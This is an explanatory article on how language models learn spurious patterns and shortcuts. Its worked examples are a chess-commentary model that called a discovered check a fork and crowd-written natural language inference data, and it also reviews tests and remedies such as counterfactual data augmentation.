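# Spurious patterns in language models and the plausible but wrong expert statements they produce

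## What a spurious pattern is and why test scores can hide it

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is and writes by choosing among the probable ones. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, write fluently about chess, law and medicine, but some of what they write is false in ways that non-experts are unlikely to notice. One source of these errors is the spurious pattern, a regularity that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, and a program that relies on the grass to identify cows fails when the cow is on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped similar failures in image recognition, language processing and game-playing under the name shortcut learning.

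### How training rewards whatever predicts

To train a language model, a program cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model the beginning of a passage. The model returns a probability for every token that could come next. The program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11; if it was 0.1, the penalty is about 2.30. An optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, of which large models have billions) to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. The average penalty is called cross-entropy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat it as the standard objective of this first and largest stage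 of training.

The formula has no term for why a token is the right one. Any feature of the preceding text that raises the probability of the right token lowers the penalty, and the optimiser will tend to keep it. If the word "fork" tends to follow descriptions of a certain kind of chess position, any feature that distinguishes those positions will help predict the word, whether it is the property chess players mean by "fork" or something that usually accompanies it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that in machine learning generally, including next-token prediction, the developer specifies which outputs count as correct but not how the model should arrive at them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, add that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly,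 and that developers have only limited control over which of them the optimiser finds.

### The terms

The intended concept is the property that does make an answer right. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious pattern instead of the intended concept. Because spurious patterns are in the data and shortcuts are in the model, a dataset can be full of spurious patterns that a given model never uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same distinction between patterns and shortcuts.

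A counterexample is a case where the spurious pattern and the intended concept give different answers, such as the cow on the beach. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later used on. A shift causes errors when it makes counterexamples common.

Clever Hans, a horse that his owner exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse was responding to the questioner's involuntary movements. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but 2 of 35 when he could not.

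Deciding which patterns are spurious takes more than statistics. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, describes such correlations as coincidental or caused by an outside variable. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers in a first round and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Their example is a program for detecting pneumonia that relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, in a slightly different position at each hospital. One can object that the token is irrelevant to the task, that the program will fail at other hospitals, that no physician would diagnose this way, or that patients may come to harm. These are four separate standards, and a pattern can fail one and meet another. Geirhos and colleagues point out that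 in medicine one may want a program to improve on human judgment, which weakens the objection that no physician would diagnose this way.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, offers a more practical way to test a feature, which is to change it and check whether the right answer changes too. In a collection of reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" will correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with another noun usually leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Someone has to know what the right answer would be after the change, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

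### An invented example from chess

Chess suits the purpose because players agree on what their terms mean. Language models also write about the game. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system whose commentary human judges preferred to that of earlier systems.

A fork is a move that leaves one piece attacking two or more enemy pieces at once. For example, a knight can fork a king and a rook. The king has to get out of check, so the rook is usually lost. A discovered attack is an attack that opens when another piece moves out of the way, as when a bishop moves aside and the rook behind it attacks the enemy queen. If the target is the king, the move is a discovered check. The bishop may also attack something from its new square. Both kinds of move can therefore create two new attacks, which come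 from one piece in a fork and from two pieces in a discovered attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection of annotated games contains 1,000 positions in which the last move created two new attacks. Of these, 900 are forks, 100 are discovered attacks and none are both. A model trained on the collection learns the rule "two new attacks means fork". The developers test it on held-out positions (positions from the same source that they kept out of the training data), and it scores 90%. It scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of forks and discovered attacks, and 0% on discovered attacks alone.

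The rule is right on every fork and wrong on every discovered attack, so its score is the share of forks in the test. A model that applies the intended concept but errs at random on one position in ten also scores 90% on the held-out positions, and it scores about 90% on the other two tests. The held-out score alone does not distinguish the two models, but a player who relied on the first would get a wrong label every time a discovered attack came up. If the developers then released that model to beginners in whose games 40% of such positions were discovered attacks, this change in the mix of positions, called a distribution shift, would lower its score to 60% even though the model had not changed.

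The same numbers show how strongly training rewards the pattern. A model with no information would give "fork" and "discovered attack" even odds and receive an average penalty of 0.69 per position. A model that relied on the number of attacks would minimize its penalty by giving "fork" a probability of 0.9 every time, for an average of 0.33. A model that used the intended concept could bring the penalty close to zero. The shortcut therefore achieves a little over half of the possible reduction, and the rest remains as an incentive to learn the concept. With 990 forks and 10 discovered attacks, that incentive shrinks to 0.06. With no discovered attacks, it disappears, because the two rules give identical answers on every training case.

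Some formal definitions would exclude this chess example. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts a feature as spurious if, during training, it gives information about the answer that the core feature doesn't, but gives no such information once the model is in use. The number of new attacks adds nothing to knowing which piece attacks what, in training or afterwards. But a model can do fairly well without that knowledge, so the example better fits the broader definition, under which a spurious pattern only has to predict the answer without being the reason for it.

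Geirhos and colleagues produced the effect in a small real network, which they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which one the network had learned. The result is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does, since the researchers note that a network designed to handle every part of the picture alike could not have taken this shortcut.

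The remedy is to look at counterexamples separately. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing programs that sort texts into categories, does this by comparing two rates. The first is how often the program gives the label that goes with a surface cue when the cue is present but the label is wrong. The second is how often it gives that label when the cue is absent. In the chess example, this would mean comparing how often the model writes "fork" for discovered attacks with how often it does so for positions without two new attacks. The two rates would be similar for a model that blundered at random.

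### Other ways of being wrong

False model output is usually called "hallucination", which Kalai and colleagues define as a plausible falsehood. The term covers errors with quite different origins, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call grouping them together unhelpful. Errors from spurious patterns are one kind and should be distinguished from at least three others.

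A random slip happens because models choose their words partly by chance, so a model that usually answers a question correctly may occasionally get it wrong. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that was asked several times for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

When a model has a gap in its knowledge, it has no good basis for any answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model that has seen the date at most once can do little better than guess. Their theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays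 wrong.

A memorised falsehood is an error that was already in the training text. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of questions that tests for these errors, which it calls "imitative falsehoods". If enough chess websites called a famous discovered attack a fork, a model could repeat the mistake without using a shortcut.

A spurious pattern can cause errors even when every sentence in the training data is true. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 20,000 invented people, each with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. The researchers set the probability that a person's surname determined an attribute, which was otherwise assigned at random. Every statement about these people was accurate. As the researchers raised the probability, the models made confident errors in line with the surname more often, and methods that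 look for signs of uncertainty caught fewer of them. The researchers also asked commercial and open models, including GPT-5, factual questions ten times each. The more often the things named in the question and answer appeared together in Wikipedia articles, the more consistent the ten answers were and the higher the models rated their own confidence, even when the answers were wrong. This second finding is weaker evidence, because appearing together in Wikipedia is only a stand-in for a spurious pattern, and true facts also tend to involve things that appear together.

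Asking the same question repeatedly is therefore a useful first step in sorting errors. Slips and guesses vary, while memorised falsehoods and shortcut errors mostly come back the same. Varying the case helps separate those last two, because a memorised falsehood is attached to a particular claim, whereas a shortcut produces the same kind of error on chess positions that have never occurred before. The categories can overlap. Wang and colleagues also trained their models to answer "I don't know" about people absent from the data, and they did so less often when surnames predicted attributes more strongly. A model that has not learned someone's birthplace and fills it in from the surname has both a gap in its knowledge and a spurious pattern.

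Researchers disagree about why a model learns the pattern instead of the concept. The training data may contain too few counterexamples to separate the two. The learning process may favor whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn, even when the data contains counterexamples. Or the model may lack information that the concept depends on, as a commentary model would if its input didn't show which pieces attack which. Some also claim that the problem goes away in larger models trained on more text.

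## A chess model that called a discovered check a fork

In 2022 a language model that comments on chess games called a discovered check a fork. Its developers, Lee and colleagues, printed the comment in an appendix and suggested in one sentence that the model may have learned to write "fork" whenever a move creates two new attacks. They did not follow up on the idea, but they also printed the model's input, so readers can check which pieces attacked which and how much support the suggestion has.

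Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, place the system among early work on chess commentary. More recent programs choose a move themselves and then explain it. Bhaskar and colleagues' own program does this, and they say it plays near the level of a typical grandmaster. But *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) still lists nonexistent threats among the errors in newer models' chess commentary.

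### How the system divides the work

The comments came from gameknot.com, a website where players annotate their own games move by move. Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, had already collected comments on about 298,000 moves from the site and sorted the sentences into six categories. About 31% described the move, 8% judged its quality and 4% compared it with another move. Others dealt with plans, the general state of the game or the players' feelings. Lee and colleagues gathered 373,919 examples, each with a position, a move and a comment, and built their system for the first three categories.

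The basic task is to estimate P(C | G, M), the probability of a comment C given the position G and the move M. A model that learns only this will pick up the site members' judgment along with their vocabulary. The researchers wanted the judgment to come from Leela, a chess engine that plays at a superhuman level but does not explain its moves, so they added a set of labels T, called tags, and trained the model to estimate P(C | G, M, T). They used BART, a general-purpose language model that reads one text and writes another.

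During training, the tags come from the human comment. The first three record the type of comment, the commenter's verdict on the move (excellent, good, inaccuracy, mistake or blunder), and any alternative moves the commenter mentioned. Two more record the comment's length and its pronouns and names. For each of the first three tags, the researchers labelled between 610 and 1,800 comments by hand, then used those labels to train smaller programs to label the rest. A new game has no human comment, so the user picks the type of comment and Leela supplies the verdict and the alternative move.

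Leela estimates the probability of winning after the move played and after the best move available. The verdict depends on the difference, which is zero if the player found the best move and grows with the size of the error. The researchers divided this scale into ranges taken from Chess.com, whose help page, *How are moves classified?*, also describes a system based on the player's probability of winning. The tag "excellent" therefore means that a move barely lowers the probability of winning, if at all, but it doesn't indicate why the move is good.

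The smaller programs made a fair number of mistakes. The one for move quality reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false labels) of 0.67 on comments it had not seen. That test used only about 60 comments, a tenth of the 610 labelled by hand. The tag for alternative moves did not record whether the commenter thought the alternative better or worse. In one printed example, Leela's preferred move was a pawn to g3, but the model wrote "No better was 20.g3" and gave a line in which a queen is captured. Lee and colleagues attributed this error to the tag and proposed a fix.

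### What the input contains

The model's input is all text. It starts with the moves of the game so far and the move under discussion, followed by a list of all the pieces with their squares, a list of all the attacks on the board, and then the tags. Each entry in the attack list names an attacking piece and its target.

Both lists describe the board after the move without marking which attacks are new, so the model would have to work that out from the move and the history. The lists also leave out which pieces protect each other, which moves are legal and what may happen next. Lee and colleagues observed that reasoning errors often involved this kind of information. For one queen move, for example, the model correctly wrote that the queen attacked a certain pawn, which was in the list. It also wrote that the queen protected a rook, which was false and could not be checked against the list.

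Jhamtani and colleagues had given their model only the attacks by and on the piece that had just moved. With that input, two targets for the moved piece are enough to identify a fork. In the later system's input, two attacks may come from different pieces, so identifying a fork requires checking whether the same piece makes both.

### The false fork

Chess players name squares by a letter from a to h for the column and a number from 1 to 8 for the row. Black had a rook on h6 and a bishop on h3, and the white king stood on h1, so the bishop blocked its own rook. On move 29 Black moved the bishop to f1, written 29...Bf1+, where the plus sign means check. This opened the h column, so the rook now attacked the king.

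The input listed four attacks by Black:

- the rook on h6 attacks the king on h1
- the queen on d6 attacks the pawn on b4
- the queen on d6 attacks the pawn on e5
- the bishop on f1 attacks the bishop on e2

The queen already attacked both pawns before the move, so only the rook's and bishop's attacks are new. The rook's attack makes the move a discovered check, and the bishop adds a second attack from its new square. The bishop does not attack the king, because bishops move diagonally and f1 and h1 are on the same row.

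Leela tagged the move "excellent". The model wrote: "! Both bishops are lost. This check forks the king and the bishop." Lee and colleagues noted that Black attacks the king and a bishop after the move, but that this is not a fork. They added that it "may be a spurious pattern that the model has learned", in which two attacks that appear together after a move count as a fork.

To compare the suspected rule with the real one, let N be the set of (attacker, target) pairs for the attacks that a move creates. Any attack by the moved piece from its new square counts as new.

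- **Suspected rule:** the move is a fork if N contains at least two pairs.
- **Fork condition:** the move is a fork if N contains at least two pairs with the same attacker and different targets.

For 29...Bf1+, N contains (rook on h6, king on h1) and (bishop on f1, bishop on e2). The two pairs have different attackers, so the move satisfies the suspected rule for "fork" but not the fork condition. The condition must count only attacks that the move creates, because otherwise the queen's existing attack on two pawns would make almost any move by Black a fork. The attack list included every attacker, so the model had the information it needed to reject the label.

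A beginner who believed the comment would expect Black to win a bishop, but Black has a forced checkmate. White's bishop and rook both attack the bishop on f1, but White cannot take it because White has to answer the check first. The king cannot escape because the bishop on f1 guards g2, the only free square off the h column. If White blocks on h5 with the bishop, Black's rook takes it with mate. If White's queen takes the rook on h6, Black's queen recaptures with check, White's bishop blocks on h5, and the queen takes it with mate. The move deserved its "excellent" mainly because it guards g2, which the comment left out.

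The researchers also had the model compare the same move with an alternative, queen to g6. They supplied the alternative as a tag but gave no verdict. The model's comment opened with "?", the usual sign for a mistake, and said that the alternative forced "mate in 1", which the researchers marked as incorrect. In this example, at least, the model got the verdict wrong once Leela no longer supplied it.

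Correct verdicts with false reasons are common in the appendix, which prints comments on twelve positions from two games. According to the researchers' notes, six of the twelve comments written with a verdict tag contain a false explanation, and none of the six contradicts Leela's verdict. One correctly called a pawn move a "big mistake" but then described queen and bishop moves that made no sense in the position. The researchers do not say how they chose the games, so six out of twelve cannot be treated as an error rate. Their notes are also lenient, accepting "This is the only move available" as a reasonable comment on a capture even though the same model named two alternatives when it wrote a comparison.

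### How much support the suggestion has

Of the twelve moves, only 29...Bf1+ creates attacks by two different pieces. Two others each create two attacks by a single piece, and the model's comments on them don't contain the word "fork".

| Move | New attacks | Suspected rule | Fork condition | "Fork" in the comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29...Bf1+ | rook on king, bishop on bishop | met | not met | yes |
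| 20.Qb5 | queen on two pawns | met | met | no |
| 4.Bxc6 | bishop on two pawns | met | met | no |

The absence of "fork" in the last two rows is weak evidence against the suspected rule, because other black pieces protected all four pawns and players seldom call a move a fork when it wins nothing. A comment also mentions only one or two of the many things true of a position. Still, two new attacks do not always lead the model to write "fork".

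Lee and colleagues also trained a version of the model that received no information about the game, for comparison. For an earlier move in the same game, this version wrote "Forking my king and rook", although Black attacked nothing after that move. Players on the site evidently use the word "fork" often enough for a model to produce it without any information about the game.

The researchers did not test what caused the model to call the discovered check a fork. They do not report how often players on the site call a discovered attack a fork. They also did not alter the position, for instance by removing the white bishop from e2, to check whether the model would stop using the word. The model may have misread its input, or it may have copied a loose use of the term from its training data.

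### Two more comments under suspicion

Lee and colleagues flagged two other comments, both from the second game, just as tentatively. They wrote "might be" of one and "may be" of the other.

In the first, Black castled queenside, a single move that takes the king from e8 to c8 and the rook from a8 to d8. The model wrote, "Getting the King to safety and getting the Queen connected." The part about the king is right. Players call two rooks connected when they stand on the same row with nothing between them, so that each protects the other. But Black's queen had already left the back row for f6. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate castling with a connected queen because the queen is usually still on the back row when Black castles.

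That explanation requires the association to come mostly from kingside castling, because Black can castle queenside only when d8, the queen's starting square, is empty. The comment is also less clearly false than the one about the fork. Black's queen protected the rook on d8 along a diagonal, although the rook did not protect the queen.

The second comment was about White's next move, queen from d1 to d2. The model wrote that "White's Q moves out of the line of fire", but nothing had been attacking the queen. The attack list for the position before the move shows only one attack by Black, on a knight. Lee and colleagues point out that players often make this queen move when Black has a bishop on g4. From there the bishop pins the knight on f3, because it can take the queen behind the knight if the knight moves. In this game the bishop was on d7.

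Here the spurious pattern would be a familiar queen move, and the intended concept would be a threat to the queen. This explanation is plausible, and the researchers could easily have tested it by comparing the model's comments on positions with the bishop on g4 and positions with it on d7, but they did not do this either. They also thought that familiarity could produce acceptable comments. In the Ruy Lopez opening, the model recommended a bishop retreat to e2 that appeared nowhere in its input, and they attributed this to how common the move is in that opening.

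### What the judges preferred

To evaluate the whole system, Lee and colleagues hired judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Applicants first had to find the checkmating move in two positions, choosing from three moves for each. Someone who guessed would pass one time in nine. The judges then read two sets of comments on a sequence of three positions from a game and chose the better set. Each comparison covered 100 sequences, and a majority of three judges decided each one.

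Judges compared the full system with three others: the version with no information about the game, a version with the moves, pieces and attacks but no tags, and the 2018 model. The table gives the share of sequences in which most judges preferred the full system.

| Type of comment | Against no information | Against moves, pieces and attacks | Against Jhamtani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the move | 55% | 59% | 72% |
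| Quality of the move | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Comparison with another move | 67% | 54% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that their system "strongly outperforms" all its rivals, and the figures support this for the 2018 model. But with 100 sequences, chance can shift a result by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the four results between 54% and 59% are compatible with no preference.

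The surprising result of those four is for descriptions of moves, which should be the easiest kind of comment to check. The full system got only 55% against a model that knew nothing about the game. The judges may not have noticed that the other model's comments had no connection to the board, or the full system may have made nearly as many errors. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because judges gave one overall preference and did not mark individual claims as true or false. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) later reported a claim-by-claim check of chess commentary, done with the help of chess software.

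Judges could also give a reason for their choice, and the researchers sorted random samples of 100 reasons for preferring the full system and 100 for preferring a rival. Accuracy accounted for 36% of the first sample and 15% of the second, while uninformative reasons such as "Just my opinion" made up 42% and 68%. One judge complained that both systems had missed a queen check that forked the king and queen, so that judge would probably have questioned the false fork. Others disagreed with comments that were accurate according to Leela. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that human preference may be an insufficient standard for systems that play better than people.

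### Where the model puts the pieces

Some comments contradicted the position in the input. To test how well the model tracked the board, Lee and colleagues gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "White's bishop on", and computed the probability of each of the 64 squares as the continuation. They scaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and counted an answer as correct if the most probable square held a white bishop. They repeated this for every type of piece on the board, for both players, in 500 positions that the model had not seen in training.

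| Input | Probability on correct squares | Most probable square correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| No information | 8.2% | 15.4% |
| Moves of the game | 31.3% | 42.8% |
| List of pieces | 65.7% | 80.6% |
| Moves and list of pieces | 65.8% | 79.1% |
| Everything, including attacks and tags | 58.9% | 72.6% |

The list of pieces contains the answer, so a program that looked it up would always be right, but even the best model was wrong in about one case in five.

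Performance was eight percentage points lower with the full input than with the list of pieces alone, although the full input contains that list. A model that ignored everything else in the input could have matched the 80.6%. The additional text mostly restates the position in other forms, and none of it makes a bishop's location harder to determine. The most likely explanation is that the model uses parts of the input that are irrelevant to the question, and the researchers write that the result hints that "some input tokens are being misused".

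The errors suggest one way this could happen. The model did best on pieces that had moved recently, and it sometimes named the square of an opponent's piece that had just moved. In human comments, the words "bishop on" usually introduce a piece that has just moved, so preferring recent squares is a good way to predict what a commenter will write. It fails when the sentence is about the other player's bishop. Training rewards the model for predicting comments, and the additional inputs did help with that, since the model's perplexity fell as the researchers added them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text and is calculated as the exponential of the average training penalty.

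The result has limits. Each row of the table comes from a separately trained model with only one score, so we can't tell how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the models again. The prompts also differ from the model's normal task, which is to write a whole comment about the latest move. Adding the moves to the list of pieces lowered the score by 1.5 points, and adding the attacks and tags together lowered it by another 6.5. The researchers report no score for a model with only the pieces and attacks, so the model may have misused the attack list, which it needed to tell a fork from a discovered check, or only the tags.

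## The view that the training data is at fault

One explanation for shortcuts is a poor mix of training examples. Training on 900 forks for every 100 discovered attacks gives a model little incentive to work out which piece attacks what, and a better mix of positions would provide that incentive. The best evidence for this view comes from a language task, where researchers traced spurious patterns to the people who wrote the examples.

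### Clues left by the writers

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The best-known dataset, SNLI, contains about 550,000 pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers captions of photographs from Flickr and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

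The right label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a program that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six of them. Even these classifiers, which were primitive by today's standards, could find the clues, and that strengthens the point about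 the data.

The clues, which researchers call annotation artifacts, came from the workers' habits. Workers could quickly contradict a caption about someone doing something by writing that the person was asleep, and 88% of the uses of "sleeping" that Poliak and colleagues counted in SNLI were in contradictions. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a reason or purpose that the caption didn't mention, which made these sentences longer. The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits, since they included a worked example about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral one.

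Gururangan and colleagues then checked whether models that saw both sentences also relied on the clues. They divided the test pairs into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models depend heavily on the clues. However, the pairs without clues may also be harder for other reasons. The model must also have made some use of the premise, because 72.7% is about twice what guessing would achieve.

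A clue in the hypothesis also need not be spurious. In one of the ten datasets, the hypothesis-only program correctly accepted that some experts were "sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. Poliak and colleagues regard this as general knowledge rather than a quirk of the dataset. The giveaways in SNLI are different because they depend on how people wrote the examples. According to the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is correlated with contradiction in the crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the giveaways, which *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found in machine-written hypotheses.

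### A statistical test

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) generalised these observations in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should predict the label on its own. If there are two labels, each should accompany any given word half the time. Even "amazing" should not predict a favourable review, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems and count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

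Real datasets fall short of this, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of human bias to explain why. Suppose a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever a certain feature appears with the less expected label, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. Of every 100 examples with the feature, 50 have the expected label and all of them stay. Of the other 50, only 50(1 − r) stay. The share with the expected label is therefore

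50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

Without bias (r = 0) the share is 0.5, and it rises toward 1 as r approaches 1. Collecting more examples in the same way does not bring the share back to 0.5. To get the invented fork data from a balanced pool, someone would have to discard eight of every nine discovered attacks.

To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share of a label among the examples with a feature, p, to the share expected without bias, p₀. With n examples, the test statistic is

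z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

The z-statistic measures how far the observed share lies from the expected one, in units of the variation that chance would produce. In the fork data, 900 of the 1,000 positions with two new attacks are forks, so p is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.5. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by the standard error of 0.0158 gives a z of about 25. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI and, because they ran so many tests, set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of roughly 5. A very large number of words exceeded it, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to".

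A high z shows that a correlation is real but not that it is strong. If a feature had the expected label in 51% of a million examples, z would be 20, but a model that relied on it would hardly do better than guessing. Gardner and colleagues therefore also checked whether models were sensitive to words with high z. They gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label to the 50 with the lowest. The label's probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

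The test also cannot distinguish a spurious pattern from the intended concept. In the fork data, there are 900 positions where one piece newly attacks two targets, and all 900 are forks. The z for this feature is 30, higher than for the shortcut. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to simple features, by which they mostly mean words, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. In chess, someone who knows the game would have to decide which of the two features is spurious.

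### Adding counterexamples

If a lack of counterexamples causes the problem, adding some should help. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, created counterexamples by paying crowd workers to turn favourable film reviews into unfavourable ones, and the reverse, while changing no more than necessary. A word such as "horror", which tends to appear in unfavourable reviews, usually stayed in the edited version, so it occurred once with each label and no longer predicted either.

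The table compares two kinds of model, each trained on 3,400 reviews that were either all original or half original and half edited. One is a support vector machine, which in this study used only the words in a review, not their order. The other is BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text (pretraining). Such a model then needs only a shorter round of training on the task (fine-tuning).

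| Model | Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | original | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Support vector machine | original and edited | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | original | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | original and edited | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Training on the edited reviews greatly improved the weaker model and only slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Part of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT could learn to tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Reviews from other websites are a better test because the editors did not change them. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

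Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit SNLI pairs, so that the same hypothesis appeared with different labels depending on the premise. After training on 8,300 edited pairs, a program that saw only the hypotheses scored 44% on the original test set, about 16 points below the 60.2% it scored after training on 8,300 original pairs. It scored 69% after training on 500,000 original pairs, but comparing that score with the 44% exaggerates the effect of the editing because the training sets differ so much in size.

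Edits can also create new patterns. If every edit reverses the label, the words the editor leaves alone end up with the opposite label, so the edited texts contain the old clues in reverse. Findings by Gardner and colleagues fit this explanation. In another set of film reviews, where every edit had changed the label, the edited reviews alone had about as many giveaway words as the originals. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where the edits changed the answer a little less than half the time, they removed nearly all the giveaway words. Training data for film reviews therefore needs both the original and edited versions, as in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues.

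The benefits have not been consistent. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Huang, Liu and Bowman in which, according to its title, augmented SNLI data generalises no better than unaugmented data. One possible reason is that minimal edits are too uniform. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a language model make larger changes to reviews, and in some settings the changed reviews improved accuracy more than human edits did. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) automates more of the process. Its method finds the two-word phrases that best predict a label and has a language model rewrite examples containing them, until each phrase appears about equally often with two conflicting labels.

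### How many counterexamples a model needs

The training data may not need to be fully balanced. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) looked at a shortcut in MultiNLI, answering "entailment" whenever the premise and hypothesis share most of their words. The shortcut works for "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran", which entails "The doctor mentioned the manager", but fails for "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", which does not entail "The manager saw the tourists". Among the 393,000 training pairs, the researchers found 727 counterexamples, or about one in 540, in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail it.

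Pretrained models learned from these rare cases. On HANS, a test for this shortcut, BERT scored 62.5%, while a copy without pretraining scored 49.9%, which is chance. When the researchers removed the non-entailed training pairs with the most shared words, up to 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models also fell to about chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. This is strong evidence that counterexamples in the data matter, because the researchers changed the data and the models' behaviour changed with it. However, they removed far more than the 727 pairs, so pairs with only partial overlap must have contributed too.

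The results were less encouraging on a second task, in which the program decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The shortcut here is to answer yes whenever the questions contain the same words. The training data had 247 counterexamples among 364,000 pairs. On a test made of pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", BERT scored 36.1%, while the copy without pretraining scored 40.6%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on nearly 12,000 such pairs, accuracy rose slowly and only just reached about 90%. With the same number of HANS examples, it quickly reached 100%. The researchers attribute the difference to the Quora questions being more complex, as they are more than twice as long on average.

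These experiments also limit what the data can explain. BERT and its copy without pretraining learned from the same MultiNLI pairs, yet only BERT rose above chance on HANS. During fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping after the third pass would have produced a model that relied more on the shortcut, even though the data contained the same counterexamples.

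### The dispute over balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that no dataset can be balanced enough to remove every spurious pattern. In their example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are labelled favourable, and "very bad" and "not good" unfavourable. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four word pairs and then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". One would therefore have to balance pairs of words as well, then longer combinations.

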